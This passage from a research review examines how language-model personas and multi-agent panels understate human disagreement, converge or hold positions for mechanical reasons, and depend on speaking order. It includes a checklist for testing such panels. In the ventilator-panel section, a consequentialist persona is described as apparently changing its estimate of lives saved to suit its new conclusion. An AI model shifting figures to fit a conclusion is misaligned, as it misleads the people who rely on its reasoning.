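A score of 1 means the simulated people come as close to the real ones as a second sample of real people would. Higher scores mean the simulation leaves some real people without a close match. Kumagae and Kaneko tested six language models on American respondents from two surveys, giving each model up to eight details about each respondent.

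| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A statistical model that preserves links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn independently from the real totals | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

A crude way to simulate a person is to draw the answer to each question independently from real people's answers to that question. The answers can contradict each other, so the simulated person might be both devout and an atheist. All six language models did worse than this method in the main test.

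The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the hats held answers from the people used in the test, while the language models had only the demographic details. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore corrected the models' answers so that the totals for each question matched the real ones. The gaps fell to 1.13–1.15 on the first survey and 1.18–1.23 on the second, slightly better than the hats but worse than the statistical model. So the models got the totals wrong, and even with the right totals they combined opinions in ways that people don't.

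Some models, including Llama 3.3 70B, mostly generated people with typical combinations of views and missed people with unusual ones. On the election survey, others produced combinations unlike any real respondent's. Generating more people helped only slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, the three models tested at that size still scored above 1 on the World Values Survey. Larger models and more reasoning reduced the gap to about the level of the hats on the election survey, but never to the level of the statistical model.

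Common measures miss all this because they add up answers across people before comparing them. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a group changes neither the group's totals nor its score on one published measure of correlation. On the World Values Survey, the hats scored 0.994 on that measure, while two halves of the real data scored 0.995 against each other.

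### Why simulated people agree too much

Part of the trouble is how models choose an answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78 per cent of 200 attempts. When they told it to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent of the time, it always answered A. But when they asked it to state the probabilities, it gave 70 and 30 per cent.

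The same thing happened with opinions. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 Pew survey questions as each of 100 demographic personas, then compared the totals with those of real Americans. They measured the difference by total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the two sets of totals to match. If real opinion splits 50, 30 and 20 per cent among three options and every persona picks the first, the distance is 0.5. The personas' average distance from the real totals was 0.46. When the researchers instead asked the model, without personas, how the public would divide on each question, the distance was 0.22.

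When Jang and colleagues gave the personas the demographic details of people who had really answered each question, the personas' answers were still further from the real totals than the model's descriptions were, at a distance of 0.48. Even on the 25 questions where the model's descriptions of public opinion were least accurate, they were closer to the real totals than the personas' answers were (0.34 against 0.49).

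Jang and colleagues also asked some personas the same question 50 times, and 57 per cent of persona-question pairs produced the same answer every time. Whether this is a fault depends on what the persona represents. If Mill has a settled view of inheritance tax, a good Mill persona should give it every time. But "a Democrat in her forties with a degree" describes a great many people who disagree with one another, and a persona that always gives the same answer makes them look unanimous. Panels mix personas of individuals, such as Kant, with personas such as "a Kantian", which stands for a school whose members have argued with each other for two centuries.

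The training that makes a model follow instructions seems to worsen the problem. Jang and colleagues tested one family of open models, OLMo-2, after every stage of training. The average distance from the requested distributions rose from 0.24 before instruction training to 0.44 at the end. In another family, a large amount of extra training on computer code had no such effect. Varying the order of the options and the wording of the question from one persona to the next partly helped, reducing the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. It also brought the differences between Democratic and Republican personas closer to the real ones, so it did more than add noise. It was still much less accurate than asking the model directly for the division of opinion.

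Some disagreement would be lost even with a perfect understanding of every person. Suppose 60 of 100 people with the same background favour a policy. The best guess about each one is that they favour it, but making that guess for all 100 produces a unanimous group and is right 60 times. Ku and colleagues found evidence of this in a 2024 Taiwanese election survey. They gave language models 28 of each person's answers and had them predict 14 others. The best language model was right 52.1 per cent of the time, compared with 46.6 per cent for always choosing the most common answer. A random forest, an ordinary statistical method trained on about 960 other respondents, was right 58.3 per cent of the time, but its predictions had 72 per cent of the real spread, compared with 84 and 85 per cent for the two best language models. Variance collapse therefore partly results from asking for one best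 guess per person, and a method can predict individuals better while making the group look more uniform.

A persona's description can narrow opinion as well. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, started with basic census details and had models fill in more and more of each person's life. The more of the description a model had written, the further the simulated opinions moved from real ones, usually to the left. In one run with Llama 3.1 70B, the personas with the fullest descriptions voted Democratic in every American state in 2024 and tended to prefer *La La Land* to *Transformers*. K-Dense's program for writing persona files probably carries a milder form of this risk, since it starts from the thinker's own words but lets a model choose what to keep.

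### Simulating 277 philosophers

*The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) is the nearest thing to a survey of a simulated panel of thinkers, though its subjects are living academics. Shi and Haupt collected the public profiles of 277 professional philosophers and their answers to the PhilPapers survey, which covers 100 questions on topics such as God, free will, consciousness and morality. They also had the published results of the 2020 survey, which 1,785 philosophers answered. Philosophy suits such a study because its experts disagree about nearly everything, and the survey records their disagreements.

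Seven models answered as each philosopher. The prompt gave the person's university, the place and year of their doctorate, up to five areas of specialisation and up to eight areas of interest. It did not include their name or anything they had written. The model then chose from the survey's options, which run from "accept" through "lean toward", "agnostic" and "lean against" to "reject". Shi and Haupt converted these to numbers from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.25 and calculated how much the answers to each question varied.

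| Who answered | Average variance per question | Strongest correlation between background and position | Variation that six main components explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 277 real philosophers | 0.062 | 0.57 | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.82 | 31.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.79 | 30.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.79 | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.028 | 0.71 | 33.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.66 | 29.5% |
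| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.93 | 28.9% |

The real philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the models'. A variance of 0.062 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.25, which is one step on the scale, such as from leaning towards a view to accepting it. GPT-5.1's philosophers differed by about two-thirds of a step. On ten questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same position to every philosopher it answered for. The gap depends somewhat on which option is used to represent a question with several possible answers. On Shi and Haupt's project page, which uses the most popular option instead of the one that divides philosophers most, the gap is 1.8 to 3.6 times.

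The models also relied too heavily on a philosopher's specialism. The strongest correlation that Shi and Haupt report from the survey of 1,785 people is 0.29, between specialising in metaphysics and a view called heavyweight realism. GPT-5.1's strongest was 0.93, between specialising in the philosophy of biology and the biological view of personal identity. On that view, a person survives as long as their living body does, whatever happens to their memories. Philosophers of biology mostly study topics like natural selection and have no special reason to hold this view, but both names refer to biology. GPT-5.1 also strongly associated logicians with logicism, the theory that mathematics is a branch of logic.

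Some strong associations in the simulated answers are accurate. In the large survey, 77.8 per cent of specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, 60.8 percentage points more than among other philosophers, and GPT-5.1 reproduced this association. Other associations exaggerate a real tendency. Across the seven models, simulated specialists in ancient philosophy were on average 68.9 points more likely than their colleagues to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason. The difference was only 1.9 points among the 277 real philosophers, though it was 26 points in the large survey.

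Accuracy varied by topic. The models did best on questions where philosophers mostly agree, such as whether other people have minds, and worst on immortality, arguments for God's existence, politics, true contradictions and capital punishment. Some of this variation is unavoidable, since people are harder to predict when they disagree, but the models did poorly even allowing for that. On arguments for God's existence, their typical error was 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the real group's average answer for every philosopher would have produced an error of about 0.41. Most questions that people would bring to a panel are contested ones like capital punishment, where the models did poorly.

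### The shape of disagreement

Philosophers' opinions are loosely correlated. For instance, those who think that everything is physical are more likely to be atheists. To see whether the models reproduced these correlations, Shi and Haupt used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of answers, called components, that account for the most variation. The more variation the first few components explain, the more people differ along a few broad lines, such as left and right in politics, rather than in many unrelated ways.

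For the real philosophers, the strongest component explained only 7.5 per cent of the variation, and the top six explained 22.4 per cent. The models' top six explained 28 to 34 per cent, so the simulated philosophers' views varied along fewer dimensions. The match between human and model components was close to zero for every model. The strongest human component combined questions about true contradictions, possible worlds, progress in philosophy and uploading minds to computers, while GPT-4o's consisted mostly of questions about the mind. Shi and Haupt suspect that the models group questions by topic, whereas real philosophers' views are connected across topics.

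Shi and Haupt also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on real philosophers' answers. They paired 3,434 answers with their opposites and trained the model to prefer the real answers. This brought the overall pattern of correlations between questions 60 per cent closer to the human pattern and lowered the strongest correlation between background and position from 0.79 to 0.71. But disagreement shrank further. The average variance fell by a third, and on 15 questions the model gave every philosopher the same answer.

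The fine-tuned model's errors fell from 0.54 to 0.25 in applied ethics and from 0.69 to 0.32 in the philosophy of religion, two of its worst areas. But it also answered "agnostic" much more often, which may explain some of the improvement, because an answer in the middle of the scale is rarely far from anyone's view. A model that gives such answers would also contribute little to a panel.

### How far to trust the figures

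The human data cover 277 philosophers and 100 questions, but philosophers skip questions they haven't thought about, and 81 per cent of the possible answers are missing. On average, about 53 philosophers answered each question. If the gaps fell at random, only about ten would have answered both questions in a typical pair. A correlation calculated from ten people is mostly noise, and no model could be expected to reproduce it. The near-zero match between human and model components is therefore weaker evidence about the models than it seems.

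Even fewer specialists were available. Each of the most striking comparisons, including the 1.9 points for ancient philosophy, rests on fewer than five real specialists, which Shi and Haupt acknowledge is too few for their significance test. The 26 points from the large survey are a much better guide, and even by that figure the models exaggerate the association by a factor of more than two and a half.

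The models' associations are too strong, but perhaps not by the factor of three that the contrast between 0.93 and 0.29 suggests. Shi and Haupt checked about 9,000 correlations for each model, and the largest of so many will tend to be higher in a small sample than in a large one. The maximum among their own 277 philosophers was 0.57, which is still below 0.93 but is a fairer comparison with 277 simulated ones. The 0.29 may also be too low, because a difference of 60.8 points in belief in God would produce a higher correlation than that if specialists in the philosophy of religion made up more than about 4 per cent of the survey.

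Another possible objection is that Shi and Haupt ran every model at temperature 0, but the other survey studies suggest that a higher temperature would not have restored much of the missing variety. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely next word, so two philosophers with the same profile would get identical answers, though real ones might disagree. A higher temperature adds randomness. Kumagae and Kaneko varied the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5, and no model's coverage gap moved by more than 0.033. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, raising it to 1.5 reduced the distance from real opinion by only 0.015, because the models already put so much probability on one answer.

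There is little reason to think the result is due to the models no longer being the newest. GPT-5.1 produced less variety than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Park and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed little variance compression when it had only demographic details, while Claude Opus 5.5, from two years later, showed a good deal. A more capable model may give its best guess more consistently.

Despite these weaknesses, the main finding is probably right. Several other teams, using different models and much more complete data, also found too little variety in simulated members of the public. The figures for philosophers are less certain than the finding that simulations understate their variety.

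### From professional profiles to famous thinkers

These findings apply most directly to panel members that represent a type of person. Zohny's ventilator panel included a consequentialist and an intensive-care nurse, and those descriptions contain even less detail than the profiles Shi and Haupt used. Real intensive-care nurses disagree about how to ration ventilators. A single nurse persona will tend to give the model's most typical answer for a nurse, which a reader may mistake for the profession's view. Adding five more nurse personas with different ages and home towns would probably not help much, since demographic details added little in the studies of the public.

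A persona of Aristotle or Marx draws on much more information, and Park and colleagues' results suggest that this should matter. Fuller information about a person restored more than half of the missing variety and made the simulation resemble that person more than a generic one. Designers also choose famous thinkers for their disagreements, and a model is unlikely to make Marx and Hayek sound alike on private property.

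The danger is greater on questions that the thinker's writings don't address. Park and colleagues interviewed each participant for two hours, yet the interviews directly answered only about one in ten of the survey questions and gave some basis for inferring answers to about four in ten. A treatise from the 4th century BC will cover fewer of a modern user's questions than that. For the rest, the model has to extrapolate from the thinker's reputation. Shi and Haupt's models went wrong here by taking a label such as "ancient philosophy" and giving a philosopher with that label all the opinions that seemed to go with it.

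A thinker's views on some questions don't always predict their views on others. Mill defended individual liberty and votes for women, but in 1868 he gave a speech in Parliament in favour of keeping the death penalty for the worst murders. The speech is famous among Mill scholars, so a model's training data may well include it. If Mill had never given it, a persona of him would very likely oppose hanging, as a typical liberal would, and nobody could show that this was wrong. Every thinker presumably held, or would have held, similarly surprising views that left no record. A panel will tend to omit them, which makes its members more predictable than the real thinkers.

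Living philosophers could help to measure this, since many of the 277 have published a good deal as well as answering the survey. A researcher could build one persona of each philosopher from the professional profile and another from their articles, leaving out any passage that states the answer to a survey question. If the personas built from articles disagreed about as much as the real philosophers do, most of the collapse would be due to thin descriptions, and panels of well-documented thinkers would be less prone to it. This study would extend the tests on single thinkers described earlier to a whole profession, but nobody seems to have done it yet.

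Even if the personas were perfect, a two-to-one vote among Aristotle, Marx and Mill would not show how philosophers divide, because nobody chose the three to represent philosophers in general. A user who wants to know that can often look it up in the PhilPapers results. Where no survey exists, Jang and colleagues' findings suggest asking the model directly how opinion divides, instead of creating many personas and counting their votes. The model's estimate could be badly wrong for a group that nobody has surveyed, and the user would have no way to tell. Counting personas' votes has the same weakness, and on the questions where Jang and colleagues could check, the results were about twice as far from real opinion as the model's direct estimates.

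## Experiments on discussion between personas

The simulated people in those surveys answered alone, but many panels also have their members reply to one another. Experiments on such discussions cast doubt on whether the members hold different positions and weigh each other's reasons, although a lively exchange gives that impression. The results seem to conflict at first. In some experiments, members argue and hardly any change position, while in others, members who start far apart agree within a few rounds.

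### Arguing without changing position

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three language models discuss 50 multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl and whether suicide can ever be justified. The models gave their own answers rather than playing historical thinkers or other characters. Some committees consisted of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some combined three GPT-5.6 models, and some combined models from three developers.

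Each member first chose an option and wrote a paragraph of reasons without seeing anyone else's. The members then replied to one another, for four turns in pairs and five in groups of three. At each turn, the speaker received a friendly instruction (look for common ground and concede points readily), a hostile one (stress-test every position and agree only if convinced) or no instruction. Qian measured five things.

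| What Qian measured | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reported agreement | The speaker labelled how far it agreed with the message it was answering | Strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of replies under friendly instructions, 9.5–19.3% under hostile ones |
| Agreement in the text | Another model read the reply without seeing the label | Same level as the label for 81.8–92.2% of replies |
| Change at each turn | Comparison with the speaker's previous option, in pairs | Option changed 4.1–5.2% of the time |
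| Strength of position | Probability that two of the models gave to their previous option | Above 90% on average, with little change after an objection |
| Change over the whole discussion | Comparison of each member's first and last options | Same option 92.2–96.6% of the time |

The tone instruction changed what the members wrote about each other's messages far more than it changed their answers. A reader could easily conclude that a friendly committee was united and a hostile one divided, when both held much the same positions. Even the hostile members were fairly mild. Members reported strong disagreement in only 9 of 7,797 replies.

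Objections did lead one model to rate its own reasoning lower. Qian asked Qwen3.8-27B to rate its earlier paragraph from 1 to 7, once after reading the other member's objection and once after reading filler text of the same length. In exchanges where both members kept disagreeing, the rating averaged 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the objection. Inkling, the other model Qian could test this way, hardly lowered its rating.

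Qian also privately instructed one member to oppose whatever it was answering. The share of the other member's replies that leaned towards disagreement rose from 25.7 to 76.0 per cent, but the share of members who changed their option rose only from 6.4 to 7.7 per cent. 0xNyk's council similarly orders two members to argue against a large majority. If personas respond as these models did, the order will make the discussion more combative without making the majority reconsider.

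The figure of more than 90 per cent overstates how firmly the members held their answers, because members who all give the same answer have no one to argue them out of it. Suppose a panel of three is unanimous on nine questions out of ten, and on the tenth the one dissenter gives in. Then 29 of its 30 final answers, or 97 per cent, match the first ones, even though its only disagreement has disappeared. Qian's members probably often started in agreement, since they reported strong agreement in 64.7 to 92.4 per cent of replies when given no tone instruction.

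Qian's breakdown of the two-member debates allows a fairer test. When the other member had just pushed back, the speaker switched options about 22 per cent of the time in pairs from the same model or model family, and about 11 per cent of the time in pairs from different developers. So opposition changed some members' answers, but most members kept theirs.

In the one switch that Qian prints in full, the discussion changed GPT-5.6 Terra's reading of the question rather than its moral view. Asked about the morality of homosexuality, Terra moved from "not a moral issue" to "morally acceptable" after Inkling pointed out how people ordinarily understand the question. Terra had rejected any condemnation from the start.

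Playing a character doesn't necessarily make panel members more flexible. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), simulated policy advisers often justified their positions by citing their personas' attributes and rarely reversed a position once they had stated it. Discussion tended to strengthen their starting positions.

### What disappears on the way to agreement

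Other experiments found a great deal of movement. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked both the facts and the opinions in a discussion. They took 710 disputed moral cases from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,044 news stories, and attached a yes-or-no question to each. GPT-5 split the background into short statements and marked as critical those whose omission could change the answer. Each member of a group received some of the facts and an assigned answer, wrote a post that mentioned all its facts, and revised the post over three rounds.

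The first posts contained nearly every critical fact. By the end of the third round, groups running on GPT-4.1 had stopped mentioning 54 to 73 per cent of these facts, and groups on Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 had stopped mentioning 22 to 38 per cent. Over the same rounds, the members' answers converged. The facts they still mentioned were more general than the ones they dropped. In a ventilator panel, for example, "58 patients need 32 machines" might be reduced to "demand exceeds supply".

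Revising a paragraph three times causes some of this loss even without discussion. When GPT-4.1's members revised their posts on the news stories without reading anyone else's, they lost 19.2 per cent of the critical facts, compared with 67.8 per cent when they all read each other's posts. The design probably also exaggerates the loss. After the first post, members saw their own latest post and other members' posts but not the original list of facts, and they had to reply in one paragraph. Repeating the facts in every prompt would be easy and might greatly reduce the loss.

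Wan and colleagues also told some members to be stubborn. Groups with these members kept much more of their disagreement but lost facts almost as quickly as the others. A panel can therefore remain divided and still lose most of the facts the question depends on.

In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) measured only opinions, but over a longer discussion and with a control for every run. They gave 25 personas everyday roles, such as nurse, accountant and retiree, and assigned 12 to each side of a question, with one neutral. The topics were abortion, climate policy, immigration and whether a country's politics should move to the left. Three small open models played the personas for ten rounds, and after each round another model rated every reply from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for). In the control runs, the same personas went through ten rounds, each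 reading only its own previous reply.

Fadel and colleagues tracked the variance of these scores, which is 0 when everyone takes the same position and 1 when the group splits evenly between the extremes. The average starting variance was 0.573.

| Who each persona could read | Variance after ten rounds | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.324 | 44% |
| About 6 others, mostly near neighbours on a ring | 0.165 | 70% |
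| About 6 or 7 others, mostly in the same half of the group | 0.097 | 82% |
| All 24 others | 0.075 | 86% |

In 98 of 108 discussions, the group ended with less variety of opinion than the same personas had alone. In 53 discussions, every persona that still held a position ended on the same side. The average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78 in discussion, whereas personas working alone became more moderate, with an average of 0.60. By the final round of those 53 discussions, up to 25 personas firmly agreed on abortion or immigration, although the group had started evenly divided.

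Variety fell by 86 per cent with discussion and by 44 per cent without it, so a panel's builder could attribute only about half of the loss to discussion. Fadel and colleagues suspect that part of the 44 per cent loss comes from their instructions, which told personas to match their wording to the strength of their position only in the first round.

Real groups also move towards agreement, so some convergence is realistic. *DEBATE* (2025) compared human discussion groups with simulated ones. Disagreement in private opinions fell by 0.11 among the people and by 0.33 among personas running on a small Llama model. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) also found more convergence among personas than among people, even when the personas were anchored to real participants' beliefs.

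### Convergence that corrects mistakes

Agreement would be a good sign if members were abandoning bad answers for better ones. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) tested this in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, using exam questions with known answers. Each panel consisted of three copies of one model, which answered separately and then discussed the question for three rounds. A collapse occurs when a correct majority becomes wrong, and a correction when a wrong majority becomes right.

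A single score can hide both the correct majorities that discussion creates and those it destroys. One panel, running on GLM-4.6, had a correct majority on 152 of 200 questions before the discussion and on 151 afterwards, but the discussion had destroyed six correct majorities and created five.

Across 6,925 debates, Li, Liu and Yuen recorded 253 collapses, of which 149 began in the first round of discussion. In the 6,525 debates they used for a comparison, keeping each panel's first majority would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, so discussion helped more often than it hurt on these questions.

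The improvement may not come from the other members, though. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer exam questions. Where the copies disagreed, each answered again, either after reconsidering alone or after reading the others' answers and reasons. About 37 per cent of the answers changed when the copies reconsidered alone. The majority was right 76.22 per cent of the time at first and 77.35 per cent of the time after either kind of revision, although reading one another's reasons took 57 per cent more text. In follow-up tests by Li, Liu and Yuen, discussion beat reconsidering alone by 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points, but most of the advantage disappeared when they gave partial credit for tied votes.

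On a contested question, which has no answer key, nobody can sort the changes into collapses and corrections.

### Why some groups converge and others do not

Whether members can see that they have already answered explains much of the conflict. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested this with personas of Korean citizens in groups of six, with three on each side of a policy question, such as whether to protect the environment through tougher penalties or voluntary efforts. Each persona spoke once in each of three rounds. Before the discussion and after every round, the researchers privately asked each persona which side it was on and kept the answer out of the conversation.

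Across six models, 35 to 50 per cent of the personas changed sides. Jang, Min and colleagues then reran the discussions with each persona seeing only its own speeches, and with five of the six models the groups ended in nearly the same place. On six of seven questions, groups also ended close together whether they began unanimous for one side, unanimous for the other or evenly split. This suggests that the personas mostly drifted towards the model's default position and influenced one another only a little.

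Far fewer personas changed sides when the researchers stated each persona's starting position in the conversation. A single line stating it had as much effect as a full opening speech. Qian's committees worked under this condition, since every member saw its own first answer at every turn. Before Qwen3.8-27B answered, it gave the option it then chose an average probability of 45.9 per cent. Once its answer was in the conversation, that average was 93.0 per cent. Qian attributes the increase to the model's simply having stated an answer.

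| Experiment | What members saw of their own earlier answers | Whom they heard | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian | First answer and earlier replies | One or two others | 4 or 5 turns in all | 3–8% ended on a different option |
| Jang, Min and colleagues | Their speeches, but not their private answers | 5 others | 3 rounds | 35–50% changed sides |
| Wan and colleagues | Latest post only | Some or all of the group | 3 rounds | Answers converged, and 22–73% of critical facts disappeared |
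| Fadel and colleagues | A reminder of their initial belief, and their latest reply | About 6 to 24 others | 10 rounds | Variance fell by 70–86% |

Giving a panel member a record of its first answer doesn't always keep it from changing its position. Fadel and colleagues' instructions reminded every persona of its initial belief in every round, but the groups still converged. Their models were much smaller than most of Qian's, which may be part of the reason. It may also have contributed that the personas could no longer see their own opening arguments by the third round and heard from many more participants.

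The number of peers who give an answer seems to affect whether a member adopts it. Hao and colleagues gave a GPT-4o member four peers and varied how many of them answered an exam question correctly. When none did, the member was right 5.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 14.0 per cent with one correct peer, 61.2 per cent with two and 89.2 per cent with three. One correct peer could have supplied the answer, but the member usually gave it only when at least two peers did. A persona that disagrees with the other five members of a panel is therefore unlikely to persuade them, however good its case is.

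The number of rounds probably matters less than one would expect. Fadel and colleagues' groups had ten rounds, which gave members more chances to drift than Qian's two or three turns each, but 62 to 69 per cent of the loss had already happened by the second round, when members first read one another's contributions.

The researchers also measured different things. Qian counted members who kept their option, and a member can keep the option "completely disagree" while giving up half its reasons. Fadel and colleagues measured the spread of positions, which shrinks when a persona moves from strongly to moderately in favour without changing sides. As the example of the 30 answers showed, a panel can score well on the first measure while losing all its disagreement.

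Panel members can therefore hold their positions or converge without weighing reasons much. A model tends to repeat its earlier answer when that answer is in its context, and to return to its default answer otherwise. Prompts for panels of famous thinkers usually restate each thinker's doctrine at every turn, so a simulated Marx and a simulated Hayek may keep disagreeing to the end regardless of what either has argued.

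Reading a transcript is unlikely to reveal whether the discussion changed anyone's position. Jang, Min and colleagues had two other models grade the discussions for qualities such as respect and responsiveness to earlier speakers. Groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well on nearly every quality as groups in which 47 per cent did.

### Who speaks first

In many programs, members speak one after another, so only the first speaker answers without reading anyone else's answer. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) measured how much this helps the first speaker. Each group had one strong model and two copies of a weaker one, and discussed exam questions for four rounds. The study tested ten such combinations of models. For questions on which the strong and weak models had disagreed when they answered alone, it counted how often the group adopted each side's answer.

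The strong model's answer prevailed 79.8 per cent of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8 per cent when it spoke last. The models and questions were the same, so the 21-point difference comes from the speaking order. Groups were also slightly more accurate when the strong model spoke first (68.8 against 66.4 per cent).

Manner also mattered. When Xu and colleagues told the strong model to be less agreeable, it recovered 9.6 of the lost points. A blunt Nietzsche might likewise prevail over a genial Hume simply because he is less agreeable. A moderator can push a group toward agreement. In *The Social Laboratory*, two debaters with contrarian personas agreed more by the end when the moderator's role was to build consensus than when it was neutral.

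Having all members answer at the same time removes the first speaker's advantage, but the program still has to list their answers in some order for the next round. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which the views listed later had more influence, although in their own results earlier speakers had more. Hao and colleagues found that the order of the peers' answers had little effect on one set of science questions. The direction of the effect seems to depend on the program, so a builder can't correct for it by always putting the same thinker last.

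These questions all had right answers, and results may differ for matters of opinion. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) applies the same kind of test to moral dilemmas, with Gemini, Claude and GPT taking turns in different orders. It reports the verdicts and changes of verdict separately for each order, and studies of any panel that speaks in sequence should do the same.

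### A checklist for testing a panel's disagreements

A builder can apply the same checks to a panel of thinkers with a few extra runs. A disagreement that persists through these checks is a stable difference between the personas, though the real thinkers might have disagreed about something else.

1. Collect every member's first answer in private, with its reasons, before anyone reads anyone else. Ask again in private at the end. The first answers show how divided the panel was before members could influence one another, although members on one model still share that model's errors. Comparing the two sets of reasons also shows which facts the discussion lost.

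2. Repeat the first answers several times. When Hao and colleagues put the same science questions to GPT-4o three times in identical words, 22.4 per cent of the pairs of answers differed, even with the model's randomness turned down to the minimum. If the Mill persona contradicts itself this often, one run in which it disagrees with Marx shows very little.

3. Run the panel without discussion. Give each member the same number of turns, but let it read only its own earlier replies. Suppose a vote on ventilators goes from three against three to five against one. If it does the same when nobody hears anybody, the members did not persuade each other.

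4. Change the tone. Run the discussion once with instructions to seek common ground and once with instructions to find fault, and compare the private answers instead of the politeness of the replies. Any rule that requires dissent should be off in at least one run.

5. Reverse the order in which members speak, and the order in which the program lists their answers. If Aristotle wins when he opens and loses when he closes, the panel has no verdict to report on that question, and the user should go back to the arguments.

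## Whether different members, models or sources change the result

If panel members persuade one another as little as those experiments suggest, a panel's verdict may depend mainly on which members the builder chooses, which models play them and what each member reads. Zohny's ventilator study changed the members.

### Two ventilator panels

Zohny asked two panels of six personas to vote on the same four rules for allocating 32 ventilators among 58 patients. Four personas sat on both panels. The first panel also included a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, whom a Kantian and a legal adviser replaced on the second. Both panels voted four to two to rank patients by prognosis and hold a weighted lottery if patients tied for the last ventilator.

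| Persona | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery for ties | Lottery for ties |
| Intensive-care nurse | Withdrawal allowed | Lottery for ties |
| Consequentialist | Withdrawal allowed | Lottery for ties |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery for ties | No withdrawal |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery for ties | – |
| Care ethicist | Lottery for ties | – |
| Kantian | – | No withdrawal |
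| Legal adviser | – | Lottery for ties |

Most of the argument was about whether doctors may take a ventilator from a patient who is getting worse and give it to someone with a better chance. On the first panel, the consequentialist estimated that this would save six to nine more lives than a fixed allocation. The Catholic bioethicist replied that it would make one patient's death a means of treating another, and the care ethicist replied that families would dread the next reassessment. The disability-rights advocate argued that existing impairments make many disabled patients score worse than they should.

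On the second panel, the legal adviser said that no English authority supports withdrawing treatment for someone else's benefit. The Kantian agreed that withdrawal uses patients as means, but also rejected the lottery, because it gives extra tickets to people from deprived areas and to health-service staff. The two panels chose the same rule, but the first split four to two over withdrawal and the second opposed it unanimously.

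The second panel's split was also narrower than it looks. Both rules that received votes rank patients by the same score, so they would pick the same people unless some tied for the last ventilator. A hospital could adopt both, because the no-withdrawal rule has no method for breaking ties and the lottery rule, as Zohny wrote it, doesn't cover whether doctors may withdraw a ventilator. Several personas nevertheless voted for the lottery rule because they took it to forbid withdrawal.

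Zohny's abstract says that four continuing members changed their final positions, but the recorded votes show only three changes. The disability-rights advocate chose the lottery both times. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, Zohny attributes the nurse's switch to the legal adviser's warnings. But in the parts of the justification that Zohny quotes, the nurse doesn't mention the law and praises the lottery rule for preserving the "therapeutic bond". The care ethicist, who was on the first panel but not the second, had made a similar argument.

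The consequentialist's switch is odder. The persona now counted lawsuits, harm to staff and lost public trust, which the legal adviser's arguments might have prompted. But it also estimated that giving up withdrawal would reduce the number of survivors by less than 2 per cent. With 58 patients that is about one life, compared with its earlier estimate of six to nine. Legal risk is no reason to think that withdrawal saves fewer lives, so unless the two estimates covered different periods, the persona seems to have changed its estimate to suit its conclusion.

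Zohny ran each panel only once, with the model's randomness switched on. If the new members had no influence, and each continuing persona voted for its usual rule 70 per cent of the time and for one other rule the rest of the time, each persona's vote would differ between two runs 42 per cent of the time. At least three of the four votes would differ in about one in five pairs of runs. The three changes are therefore weak evidence that membership matters. Because Zohny replaced two members together, a real effect could have come from either of them. Settling this would take dozens of runs of each panel, with one seat changed at a time. Zohny also points out that the lottery's two victories may reflect the underlying model's tendency to favour options that seem fair and uncontroversial.

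### What new labels change

Larger experiments strongly suggest that a persona's description affects its moral judgements. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) found that political ideology and personality predicted simulated debaters' moral judgements better than their other traits. Liberal and open-minded personas were also more persuasive, so a panel's verdict could depend on which side was given personas with those traits.

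In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) measured how much personas widen the range of opinions. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions from real users, on subjects such as religion, gender politics and economic systems. A single sentence giving the model an occupation, such as primary-school teacher, produced most of the gain. Adding a name, age, race and location didn't reliably help, and on some models it narrowed the range. An instruction to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect.

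With the most detailed personas in Yao's study, the number of distinct kinds of opinion rose by 46 per cent when each persona answered alone, but by only 15 per cent when five of them talked to each other. Collecting separate answers before a discussion, or instead of one, is therefore a better way to find missed considerations. Yao measured differences in meaning, so a strange or irrelevant opinion would also have counted as variety.

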